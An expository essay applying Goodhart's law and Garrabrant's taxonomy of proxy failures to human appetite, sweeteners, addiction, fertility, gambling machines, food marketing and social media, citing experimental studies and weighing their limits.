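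Some evidence already supports the role of reward. In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues let people in a brain scanner bid money for snacks shown in pictures. Some snacks got their energy mainly from fat, some mainly from carbohydrate, and some from both. People bid more for the snacks that combined the two, though these had no more calories and people liked them no better. Brain regions involved in reward also responded more strongly to the combination. Few wild foods are rich in both fat and carbohydrate, so a doughnut may be outside the ancestral range. Similarly, in *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats ate as much of a mixture of fat and carbohydrate as of a snack food, but less of either one alone.

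The bids measured wanting, which can rise while liking stays the same, so equal ratings of pleasantness in the hospital trial don't rule out stronger wanting. But Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the effect in people of healthy weight and not in people who were overweight or obese, so it may be missing in the group most important to the theory. Perhaps years of rich food dull the response, but a comparison between groups can't establish that.

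Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, went back to the hospital data to look for the same effect in 1,680 real meals. They scored each food by how evenly its energy was split:

blend index = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is the share of the food's fat and carbohydrate energy that comes from carbohydrate. An even split scores 1, and a food with only one of the two scores 0. At lunch and dinner, the ultra-processed foods that people ate averaged about 0.65 and the unprocessed ones about 0.42. Meals with a more even split also tended to contain more energy. The reward theory predicts this, but someone who eats more of every dish is also likely to get a more even mixture.

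Brunstrom and colleagues also suggest that people on the unprocessed diet filled up on fruit and vegetables because they were seeking vitamins and minerals. This explanation seems doubtful, or at least incomplete, because participants ate 99 per cent of the blueberries but only a quarter of the side salad.

The same data show that people did adjust to richer food by eating less of it. An average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 kilocalories, while an average ultra-processed meal weighed 424 grams and contained 830. At 666 grams, the ultra-processed meal would have contained about 1,300 kilocalories, so eating less avoided about four-fifths of the potential excess. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another analysis of the trial, also argues that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

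So far the evidence favours texture and energy density over heightened reward as the main cause of the extra eating, but the eating is still poorly adapted. Fullness is a proxy for having eaten enough, and it presumably evolved with food that was bulkier and took more chewing. Soft, dense food is outside that range, so the same fullness now comes with more calories.

But this would be a different kind of failure, because the eater isn't trying to be as full as possible. She stops at the usual point, but that point no longer means what it did. On its own, that is evolutionary mismatch without a Goodhart effect, as with the moth and the lamp. It becomes an extremal Goodhart effect if the change came from someone pursuing a signal, for example if people kept choosing softer and richer food because it was more rewarding, or if food companies selected recipes by how much people ate.

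### Sugar as a test of the classification

Garrabrant's example of an extremal failure was the taste for sugar. Soon after he published the taxonomy, a commenter objected that the taste had worked well, because sweetness indicated calories and calories helped people survive. The commenter argued that ancestors who found a packet of cream-filled cakes would have been better off eating them. On this view, sweetness still indicates calories, but people have an open-ended liking for something that becomes harmful in large amounts.

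The commenter wanted to keep Goodhart's law for cases where a signal no longer matches what it stands for, even within the familiar range. Artificial sweeteners, for example, supply sweetness without calories. Another suggested example was bright colour in fruit, which once indicated vitamins but which growers can now breed for on its own.

Garrabrant replied that an open-ended preference that eventually turns harmful was exactly what he meant by extremal. People "learned" that sugar was good when there was little of it, then got better at obtaining it until that was no longer true. He agreed that a mismatch between past and present isn't always a Goodhart effect, but argued that it is one when someone optimizing for the proxy has raised it enough to change the conditions.

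Much of the disagreement disappears once we name the target. The commenter was treating sweetness as a proxy for calories, and Garrabrant was treating sugar as a proxy for what is good for a person. Suppose that the good a person gets from S portions of sugar a day is

G = 6S − S²

For someone who can never find more than two portions, more is always better, since G rises from 5 to 8. It peaks at 9 with three portions, falls to 0 with six, and is −7 with seven. If each portion contains 50 kilocalories, sugar still predicts calories exactly throughout this range. The commenter is therefore right that sugar tracks energy, and Garrabrant is right that more energy isn't always good for the person. This failure fits Manheim and Garrabrant's category of the oversimplified model, in which someone learns a trend on the rising part of a curve and follows it past the peak.

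With health as the target, sugar is therefore an extremal failure. It also meets Garrabrant's condition about optimization, because people planted cane, bred beet and built refineries to satisfy their own and their customers' desire for sweetness. In Britain, yearly sugar consumption rose from roughly 4 pounds a person in 1700 to roughly 90 by 1900. If the target is energy instead, there is no failure until someone uses a low-calorie sweetener, and the classification doesn't determine which target is right.

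Honey is about four-fifths sugar, more than most chocolate bars, and the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, get something like 15 per cent of their calories from it. Writers on supernormal stimuli are therefore wrong to describe a chocolate bar, as they often do, as more sugary than anything our ancestors ate. Our ancestors lacked a supply of sugar that was easy to get, safe and available every day. The extreme in this case is the total amount, and an oversized egg is a poor model for that. The feeding trials also don't show that sugar drives overeating, since people in the hospital trial ate about the same amount of it on both diets.

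### Pornography and other proposed cases

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett has applied the idea of supernormal stimuli to much of modern life, including junk food, television and pornography. Nobody has tested most of these applications with anything like a feeding trial. A convincing case would have to identify a natural stimulus, a feature of it that the artificial version exaggerates, a stronger response to the exaggeration, and a resulting harm.

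Studies of attractiveness usually show only that people respond more strongly to exaggerated features than to natural ones. Doyle and Pazhoohi found that people rated surgically enlarged breasts as more attractive than natural ones, whatever their size. Costa and Corazza measured 776 painted portraits and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips than in photographs of people of the same sex and age. Art students exaggerated the same features when they drew themselves from memory. The theory predicts these preferences, but a taste for large eyes in paintings doesn't have to displace anything or hurt anyone.

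Donald Hilton argued in 2013 that pornography is a supernormal stimulus that can cause addiction. If pornography goes beyond the ancestral range, it probably does so in the number of apparent partners, which is far larger than anyone could have met in a lifetime. A video is otherwise a weaker stimulus than a naked person in the room, since it offers nothing to touch or smell.

Evidence of harm from pornography is hard to interpret, because heavy users differ from other people in many ways and researchers rely mostly on what users report. Joshua Grubbs and colleagues have found that moral disapproval of pornography is one of the best predictors of whether users consider themselves addicted, often better than how much they watch. Some people do lose control of their use and suffer for it, but we can't conclude from their distress alone that an exaggerated stimulus is the cause.

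## Causal failures: reward without its usual cause

When a monkey eats a ripe fig, the sugar makes the fruit taste sweet, the taste triggers pleasure and a burst of dopamine, and the monkey comes back to the tree the next day:

sugar → sweet taste → reward signal → return to the tree

In the wild the later steps rarely happen without the first, so the reward is a fair sign that the monkey has eaten something useful. People can start the chain partway along. A calorie-free sweetener produces the taste without the sugar, and a drug or an electrode can produce the reward signal without either. Sex needs a different diagram, because the reward comes long before any benefit to fitness:

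sex → pleasure
sex → pregnancy → child

Contraception leaves the first line alone and cuts the second.

A sweetener is like the stolen answer sheet in the school exam example, and an electrode is like the teacher who alters the grades. Contraception is harder to place because the three interventions Manheim and Garrabrant describe act on the proxy or on something that causes it, whereas a couple who use a condom leave the proxy unchanged and prevent the target. Contraception still fits their broader definition, in which an intervention changes the relation between proxy and target.

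Causal failures don't require a mistake. The teacher who alters grades isn't making one, and someone who stirs saccharin into her coffee knows it doesn't have the calories of sugar. When Garrabrant wrote *Goodhart Taxonomy*, most of the causal errors he could think of were mistakes that sounded silly, like eating caviar to become rich, and he thought people usually avoided them.

### Sweeteners and the signal from the gut

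*Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) showed that mice have evidence of sugar besides its taste, so even a very good sweetener might not fool them indefinitely. The study used mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. According to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, these mice at first showed no preference between sugar water and plain water. After six days of drinking one or the other on alternate days, they drank more of the sugar water. When the researchers repeated the experiment with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, the sweet-blind mice developed no such preference.

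Sugar also released dopamine in the brains of the mice that couldn't taste sweetness. But in ordinary mice, sucralose released as much dopamine as sugar did, so the sweet taste alone was enough to trigger the reward signal, and calories added nothing measurable to it.

The mice in those experiments were short of food and water, which may have made them unusually sensitive to calories. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice that were neither hungry nor thirsty a choice between a bottle of glucose solution and one of the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that mice find about equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates. Their preference shifted within a day, and after two days they drank almost nothing but the glucose.

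The second signal starts in the intestine and travels up the vagus nerve to the brainstem. Tan and colleagues found a group of brainstem neurons that respond to sugar in the gut but not to the sweetener, and used a toxin to silence them. The treated mice could still taste sweetness and preferred either sweet solution to water, but without the signal that sugar had reached the gut, they never learned to prefer the sugar to the sweetener.

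Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the signal to certain sensor cells in the gut wall. They threaded a flexible optical fibre into the intestines of mice that had learned to prefer sugar to sucralose, and used light to switch those cells off. Sugar then made up 59 per cent of what the mice drank in an hour, compared with 91 per cent in littermates whose cells did not respond to the light. The mice still drank as much in total as before. When the researchers switched the cells on in mice that had only sucralose to drink, the mice drank more of it.

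The role of the vagus nerve is less settled than these experiments suggest. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve's main branches below the diaphragm. Perhaps the body has more than one way of signalling to the brain that it has received sugar. That would make the check more robust, but it wouldn't change the result of the choice tests.

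The gut's signal, like the tongue's, is only a proxy for energy. De Araujo and colleagues attributed their mice's preference to calories. Tan and colleagues tested this with a modified form of glucose that the body can't use for energy, and the mice came to prefer it just as they preferred real glucose. Fructose, which does supply energy, did not create a preference. The gut's sensor seems to respond to molecules that a particular transport protein carries into the gut wall. These molecules are normally glucose or a close relative, so the signal usually indicates energy, but a modified molecule can trigger it without supplying any.

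Tan and colleagues also triggered the signal without any sugar. They gave mice a choice between grape and cherry drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and then added a substance to the less sweet drink that switched on the sugar-sensing brainstem neurons. The less sweet drink's share of what the mice drank rose from 18 to 61 per cent. Tan and colleagues suggest that a future sweetener might activate the sensors in both the tongue and the gut, and so satisfy sugar cravings better than present ones do. Such a product would fail more completely than diet cola if judged by the energy it provides, but it might be a great success for someone trying to eat less sugar.

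### Mismatched sweetness and calories in people

The evidence from people is weaker. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing*, a review of brain-imaging research, describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which participants couldn't tell sucrose from equally sweet sucralose, yet only the sucrose activated the dopamine regions of the midbrain. This suggests that the human brain can also distinguish the two, but brain imaging doesn't show that the difference affects what people drink.

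Studies of soft drinks come closer to everyday choice. In *A Dissociation Between Recognition and Hedonic Value*, participants tried 14 commercial drinks and preferred those with sugar, though they couldn't identify which ones contained it. The study suggests that metabolic signals might explain the preference. But participants also rated the sugared drinks as sweeter, so they may simply have preferred the taste. *Effect of Replacing Sugar with Non-Caloric Sweeteners in Beverages* used drinks that expert tasters had matched beforehand. Its participants preferred the sugared soft drink before the period of repeated drinking began, so they can't have learned the preference during the study. However, they didn't drink more of it or report wanting it more.

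A better test pairs new flavours with different amounts of energy and checks which flavours people come to like. Veldhuizen, Babbs and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of sweet taste and metabolism determines carbohydrate reward*, sweetened drinks with sucralose and added maltodextrin, a nearly tasteless carbohydrate. According to the notes filed with the study's brain scans, each participant had five flavours they liked about equally, each paired with a different amount of energy (0, 37.5, 75, 112.5 or 150 kilocalories), and drank each of them six times. A drink with fewer calories could produce greater liking and a stronger brain response than one with more, which wouldn't happen if reward simply rose with calories. The body's metabolic response was also greater when sweetness was in proportion to the calories. In people, then, reward depends partly on how well sweetness matches the metabolic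 signal, not on the metabolic signal alone.

If sweetness often arrives without energy, the body might stop treating it as a sign of energy. Researchers worried that this sensible correction could also disturb the way people process real sugar. Dalenberg, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Short-Term Consumption of Sucralose with, but Not without, Carbohydrate*, gave 45 adults seven drinks each over two weeks. One group had sucralose, one had sugar, and one had sucralose with as many calories of maltodextrin as the sugar supplied. Contrary to that worry, sucralose alone had no measurable effect on insulin or on the brain's response to sweetness. But in the group that had sucralose with maltodextrin, the early insulin response to a dose of glucose rose by nearly 40 per cent relative to the other groups, a sign that their bodies had become less sensitive to insulin.

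Seven drinks are few compared with a lifetime of fruit and cake, so people might still learn to distrust sweetness over a longer period. The three groups were also small, so the insulin result needs repeating. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children* warns that the mouse experiments do not show that the same mechanisms govern children's food choices.

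### Stimulating the reward signal directly

The gut's signal can reveal a false taste because it follows the tongue's, but it can't reveal an intervention later in the causal chain. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which mice preferred sucralose to sugar only when the researchers paired the sucralose with light stimulation of the mice's dopamine neurons. The stimulation replaced the reward that sugar normally provides after the animal swallows it.

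James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in 1954 that an animal will work for such a signal alone. They implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current but gave no food, water or mate. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When Olds and Milner disconnected the current, that rat almost stopped pressing.

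How much damage this does depends on what else the rat can do. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats access to two levers for one hour a day, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats could eat only during that hour, and some with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of it on stimulation that they starved. But Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had reported a year earlier that rats with access to stimulation around the clock still ate enough to maintain their weight. The stimulation had not abolished their hunger, and it interfered with eating more when rats had to choose quickly than when they had time for both.

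In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a human case. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. The stimulation also produced erotic feelings. Eventually she was stimulating herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

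The case leaves little doubt that she had lost control, but it doesn't show that she was enjoying herself. The erotic feelings often came with anxiety, and she never reached orgasm. Since wanting can rise without liking, her behaviour is better evidence of wanting than of liking. She also asked her family for help, which makes this a failure by her own standard, a judgement that Olds and Milner's rats had no way to report.

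### Redish's model of addiction

The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs work in a similar way, by adding a false signal that the brain can't learn to discount. He started from a standard model of learning that applies the prediction error to a chain of situations, each with a learned value V:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)
new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

The prediction error δ is the reward received, plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. The factor γ reduces the value of future rewards, and α sets how fast the animal learns. If α is 0.1 and nothing follows a snack worth 10, the snack's learned value climbs towards 10 and learning stops, as it did for the rat that came to expect its sugar.

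Redish gave the drug an extra term, D, for the dopamine that it releases by its chemical action:

δ with the drug = the larger of (r + γV(next) − V(now) + D) and D

Suppose r is again 10 and D is 2. When the learned value reaches 10, the error is still 2, so the next dose raises the value to 10.2. The ordinary calculation would now give an error of 1.8, but the error can't fall below D, so it stays at 2 and the value rises to 10.4. At 100 doses past the point where learning should have stopped, the value is 30.

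Without the floor in the equation, the drug would add 2 to each error and the value would settle at 12, where the disappointment of −2 would exactly cancel the extra dopamine. The animal would then overvalue the drug by only a fixed amount. Redish assumes that expectation can cancel the brain's response to a natural reward but can't stop a drug from releasing dopamine. The model therefore explains how someone can overvalue a drug more and more, even after years of disappointing experience with it.

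### Blocking and other tests of the model

The model makes a prediction about blocking, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the 1960s. He taught rats that a noise came before a shock. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. The rats learned very little fear of the light, though it had come before the shock every time. The usual explanation is that the rats already expected the shock when they heard the noise, so they had no prediction error from which to learn about the light.

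If Redish is right, blocking should fail with drugs. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts cocaine, and a light then appears along with the tone. The drug still produces an error of at least D, so the rat should keep learning and the light should become attractive too.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues ran this experiment with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking. Rats that already had a cue for the drug learned less about the added cue than rats without that history. In a 2014 nicotine experiment, Adi Jaffe and colleagues found no blocking in the rats that worked hardest for nicotine, but normal blocking in the others. The model may describe the animals most at risk, though dividing the rats by how much they responded leaves fewer in each comparison.

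In another test, Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equally large doses of cocaine, then cut the dose on one of them. In Redish's model, the value of that lever should keep rising, because even a small dose produces a positive error. Instead, the rats came to prefer the other lever. They had evidently noticed that the smaller dose was worse than expected and lowered the lever's value, which the model's floor does not allow.

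When Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, 94 per cent preferred the saccharin, and many kept this preference after long experience with cocaine. This conflicts with the model's implication that a drug taken often enough will eventually outrank everything else. Neither option provided calories, so the rats were choosing between two causal failures, and most chose the one that acts through taste.

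Most of the evidence for the model comes from experiments on its mechanism. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that one cue predicted sugar, then added a second cue. Ordinarily the first cue would have kept the rats from learning about the second. But when the researchers used light to stimulate the rats' dopamine neurons as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. Extra dopamine at the right moment can therefore act as a prediction error even when the reward is just what the rat expected.

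The evidence supports the central idea better than the equation. An artificial dopamine burst can teach an animal a false lesson, but the tests with cocaine suggest the animal can still correct it. Cocaine keeps dopamine high for many minutes, so it may not reproduce the brief, well-timed bursts in Steinberg's experiment. In 2008, Redish and two colleagues described ten ways decision-making can go wrong in addiction and treated the endless error signal as only one of them.

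### Whether drugs are an extremal failure instead

Another possible explanation for a drug's harm is the size of the signal. Dopamine might be a good enough guide to value within the range that food, company and sex produce, but useless far beyond it. In 1988 Gaetano Di Chiara and Assunta Imperato found that amphetamine raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats roughly tenfold. Meals typically raise it by about half. On this reading, amphetamine resembles the giant egg, and addiction is an extremal failure.

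The causal and extremal readings predict different effects from small doses. If the drug does harm because it bypasses the usual cause of reward, even a modest false signal should mislead the animal, because no benefit comes with it. If the harm comes from excess, a signal no larger than the one from a good meal should do little damage. A decisive experiment would stimulate an animal's dopamine neurons for months, keeping the response equal to a meal's in size, speed and duration. If the animal came to neglect real food, the causal reading would be right. If problems appeared only when the researchers raised the current enough to push the response beyond its natural range, the extremal reading would be right.

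Nicotine is some evidence for the causal reading. Di Chiara and Imperato found that it only about doubled dopamine, close to the increase later recorded in rats during mating, yet tobacco is among the hardest drugs to give up. Steinberg's experiment is also some evidence, because the rats learned something from the false bursts after only brief stimulation.

Nora Volkow and colleagues found that ordinary doses of methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, block more than half of the brain's dopamine transporters, the molecules that clear dopamine away. Cocaine blocks a similar share at doses that users find rewarding. But a methylphenidate pill takes about an hour to reach its full effect and seldom produces a high, while injected or smoked cocaine acts within minutes. Both drugs bypass the usual cause of reward, so the bypass alone can't explain why their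 effects differ. The speed of the signal also matters, and an unnaturally fast rise is a kind of extreme.

Both descriptions are most likely true of the worst drugs. The reward is no evidence of anything good because it arrives by a false route, and the size and speed of the signal help explain why the false lesson is so strong. The difference matters for preventing harm. A slower form of a drug, such as a nicotine patch, reduces the extremal failure, but the patch still provides none of the benefits that dopamine normally accompanies, apart from relief from the craving for a cigarette.

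### Contraception and the number of children

Contraception breaks the link between reward and genetic fitness on a far larger scale than any drug. The United Nations estimated that, at 2024 birth rates, women worldwide would have about 2.2 children each, down from about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself where few children die. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024, slightly above its record low of 0.72 in 2023.

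Contraceptives made this easier, but the decline doesn't depend on modern ones. French couples were having smaller families in the late eighteenth century, probably mainly by withdrawal. American women in the mid-1930s averaged little more than two children each, about 25 years before the contraceptive pill went on sale. In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett found that differences in how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. That figure is probably too high, because some women may have adjusted their answers to the number they already had. Still, it suggests that contraception mostly lets people act on a wish for fewer children, and that the wish has other causes.

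If the target is genetic fitness, low fertility looks like a real failure, at least in twentieth-century Sweden. Parents with fewer children can spend more on each, and that support might help the children have more children of their own. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, and some of the advantage passed to later generations. But people who had fewer children also had fewer descendants in every later generation the study covered.

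If the target is a person's own good, the birth rate is a very poor measure, because a couple with two children may have wanted exactly two. A better measure compares the number of children people have with the number they hoped for. Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer made this comparison in 2019 for women born in the early 1970s in 19 European countries and the United States. On average, these women had fewer children than women of their generation had expected when they were young, and a larger share had none than had expected to have none. In a 14-country survey published by the United Nations Population Fund in 2025, 31 per cent of people over 50 said they had had fewer children than they wanted.

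Those people have missed something they valued, but separating sex from pregnancy was rarely the whole cause. In the same survey, 39 per cent of all respondents said that money had limited or would limit the size of their family. Others don't find a partner in time, or postpone children until they can no longer conceive. Contraception plays some part, because it makes postponing possible. But a couple who can't afford a second bedroom wouldn't be better off with no control over when they had a baby.

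The old link between sex and birth also causes failures where it still holds. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues estimated that there were about 121 million unintended pregnancies a year between 2015 and 2019, nearly half of all pregnancies. An unplanned birth usually counts as a success in terms of genetic fitness, but it may be a failure for a woman who wanted no more children, because sexual desire still led to a birth.

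## Adversarial failures: temptation designed by others

A café makes money if it tricks a customer into a second cup of coffee, while someone who sweetens her coffee at home gains nothing by tricking herself into one. Like the café, any second agent with its own goal has a reason to look for cases where a person's motives lead her away from what is good for her. If she learns to avoid one of them, the agent has a reason to look for another.

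People who fool only themselves tend to find these points by accident and have little time to look for them. A company can try thousands of versions of a product on millions of customers and keep whichever sells best.

### Sensory traps in nature

An exploiter doesn't need a plan. Reed warblers judge how much food to bring to the nest partly by how many open mouths they see and partly by how fast the chicks call. A cuckoo chick that has pushed its rivals out of the nest has only one mouth to show, but it calls so quickly that it sounds like a whole brood. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble put a single young blackbird or song thrush, about the size of a cuckoo chick, into reed warblers' nests. The parents brought it less food than they would have brought a cuckoo, but when the researchers played a cuckoo's calls beside the nest, the parents brought just as much.

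Biologists call it a sensory trap when an animal exploits a response that another animal evolved for a different purpose, usually in courtship. Females of the water mite *Neumania papillator* hunt by sensing the vibrations of passing prey. Courting males tremble their legs at a similar frequency, and a female will often turn and grab the male as if he were food. Heather Proctor found that hungry females did this more than well-fed ones, which suggests that they mistake him for prey.

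Cuckoos and mites evolved to do this without understanding it. Cuckoo chicks that called faster got more food, and their descendants call faster still. A company can likewise find a weakness in its customers by keeping whatever sells, even if nobody there understands why it sells.

The exploited animals can adapt too. Males of some Mexican freshwater fish have a yellow band on the tail that looks like an insect larva, and females bite at it. In species with the most conspicuous bands, females are less inclined to treat the band as food, though it still attracts them to the male. Being fooled can even help an animal. Male fiddler crabs build hoods of sand beside their burrows, and females run to them as they would to any object that offers shelter. A female looking for a mate is safer from predators among the hoods than on open sand. So an animal tricked into a response that evolved for something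 else is a victim only if responding leaves it worse off.

### When a seller is an adversary

Shopping works much like the bounty on rat tails in Hanoi. A woman who buys the biscuits she enjoys most is paying for enjoyment, which gives bakers a reason to produce it as cheaply as possible.

Sellers can do this through any of the other three kinds of failure. For example, using a low-calorie sweetener is a causal failure whether a person adds it to her own drink or a company adds it to one it sells, but only the company's use can also be adversarial.

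Pleasing customers doesn't make a seller an adversary, since a baker who makes better bread pleases them too. The difference lies in what makes the product more attractive:

M = G + X

M is how strongly the product attracts the buyer, G is what it is worth to her by her own standards, and X is any attraction that brings her no benefit. Suppose a company can raise G by one point for $10,000 or X by one point for $4,000. With $40,000 it can make the product four points more attractive by improving it, or ten points more attractive without improving it. If buyers respond only to M, a company that improves its product loses customers to one that raises X instead, though it would gain customers if buyers could see G.

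A seller is therefore an adversary to the extent that it profits from X. Nobody can measure X directly, but a rough test is whether the buyer would have started if she had known how it would end. Some video games sell loot boxes, which contain random prizes that players can't see before they pay. A player might have refused to start the game if he had known he would spend $1,000 and six months of evenings on it. Most people who buy a birthday cake know exactly what they are getting and would buy it again.

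Value capture weakens this test. If the game has changed a player's standards, the player may say at the end that the money was well spent.

### Gambling machines

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her 2012 book *Addiction by Design*. The heaviest players told her that they played to stay in "the zone", a trance in which time and worries disappeared, rather than to win. A jackpot could even annoy them by interrupting it. Designers spoke of "time on device" and adjusted the seats, sounds and pace of play to increase it.

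One of the designs Schüll describes misleads players about their chances. A mechanical reel with 22 stops and one jackpot symbol lands on that symbol once in 22 spins, so three such reels line up once in 22 × 22 × 22 spins, or 10,648. In 1984 the engineer Inge Telnaes patented a machine in which a chip draws a random number and then moves the reel to match. Say the chip draws from 64 numbers and assigns one to the jackpot symbol, five to the blank space just above it and five to the blank just below. A player who can see three rows of each reel then faces these odds:

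| | Mechanical reel | Reel moved by the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Three jackpot symbols on the winning line | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |
| Jackpot symbol visible on a given reel | 3 in 22 (14 per cent) | 11 in 64 (17 per cent) |

The jackpot is now about 25 times rarer, yet the player sees its symbol slightly more often, usually just above or below the winning line. In the late 1980s, Nevada regulators stopped one manufacturer from programming its machines to replace ordinary losses with near-misses on the winning line itself. They still allowed reels like the one in this example.

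Luke Clark and colleagues tested the effect of near-misses in 2009 with a simple two-reel game. Volunteers found a near-miss less pleasant than a clear loss, but it made them keener to continue if they had chosen the winning symbol themselves, and only then. This is another case of wanting without liking. Near-misses also activated some of the same brain regions as wins. The role of choice may be a clue to why near-misses work. For someone throwing stones at a bird, a near-miss is good evidence that the next stone could hit. A slot machine also produces near-misses, but the player has no skill to improve.

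It is less clear that near-misses keep people gambling. Denis Côté and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who saw frequent near-misses played a third more games than people who saw none. But in 2020 Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed half a century of research, ran experiments with pigeons and people, and found little support for the effect.

The evidence is more consistent for another feature, losses presented as wins. Modern slot machines let a player bet on many lines at once, so someone who bets a dollar may get 20 cents back, with the lights and music of a win. Mike Dixon and colleagues measured how much novice players sweated, a sign of excitement, and found that they reacted about as strongly to these losses as to real wins. Other studies have found that players who experience many of these losses overestimate how often they have won.

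The gaming machine industry has a strong reason not to help problem gamblers stop, because it depends heavily on the money they lose. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers account for about 40 per cent of the money lost on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22 to 60 per cent.

### Foods from tobacco-owned companies

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, two American tobacco companies owned some of the country's largest food brands. Philip Morris had Kraft and General Foods, and R. J. Reynolds had Nabisco. In 2023, Tera Fazzino and colleagues asked whether these companies had favoured hyper-palatable foods, which combine fat, sugar, salt or starch in proportions that rarely occur in nature. A food falls into one of their categories if more than 25 per cent of its calories come from fat and at least 0.3 per cent of its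 weight is sodium.

Between 1988 and 2001, foods from tobacco-owned brands were 29 per cent more likely than other foods to meet the definition of hyper-palatable for fat and salt, and 80 per cent more likely to meet it for carbohydrate and salt. By 2018, after the tobacco companies had left the food business, the difference had disappeared because hyper-palatable foods were common regardless of who had owned the brand. More than half of the foods studied met the fat and salt definition alone.

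Fazzino and colleagues conclude that the tobacco companies selectively spread these foods through the American diet. Their figures fit that account, but would look much the same if the companies had bought brands that already made salty snacks. The later convergence could mean that rivals copied a successful exploit, or that all the companies were responding to the same customers. There is better evidence that the tobacco companies reused their methods of selling cigarettes. In 2019 Kim Nguyen and colleagues used internal documents to show how tobacco executives had applied colours, flavours and marketing techniques developed for cigarettes to children's drinks.

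A food can also meet the definition without making anyone overeat. The feeding trials suggest that softness and calories per gram explain much of the extra eating, and the definition includes neither. But a company that chose its recipes by sales could have ended up with soft, calorie-dense food without knowing that texture kept people eating.

### Self-control and collective traps on social media

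Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. Some participants received an app that let them set daily limits on their use of social media and similar apps. They didn't have to set any, but most set limits that would restrict them. Average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants would have had no reason to restrict themselves if they had already been spending only as much time on their phones as they wanted.

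Allcott and colleagues paid another group to cut back for three weeks. The group still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of the desire to scroll comes from having scrolled before. The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, while the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, but both are less than half of total use.

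Even people with perfect self-control can use a product they would rather not have. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers asked about a deactivation that included most students at the students' university, the average student would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. The first figures alone would have seemed like good evidence that students value the apps.

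Much of what a student gains by staying on TikTok therefore comes from avoiding a harm that TikTok creates, namely missing what everyone else is watching and talking about. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. After accounting for the harm to non-users, they estimated that 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the product existed. Their participants were all students, who may mind being left out more than most people do, and they were valuing a mass departure none of them had experienced.

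The two studies describe different failures. A user who exceeds a limit he set and regrets it is pursuing a reward he doesn't endorse. A student in a collective trap may be choosing her best available option, and better self-control wouldn't help. The company profits in both cases, but it didn't necessarily design the student's trap, which forms whenever enough of her friends join.

### Small average effects and consumer choice

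Sceptics reply that if these products were very harmful, people who used them more should be much worse off. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. Experiments also find small effects. In a study of about 35,000 users before the 2020 American election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some of them to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Users' emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram.

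Those results make it unlikely that social media is doing great harm to the typical user, but they can't rule out great harm to a few. An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that every user felt very slightly better, or that 6 in 100 improved by a full standard deviation, a large change, and the rest didn't improve. Gambling machines would probably look fairly harmless on average too, because most people hardly play them. An experiment in which one person leaves also misses the harm from a collective trap, because that person's friends are still on the platform.

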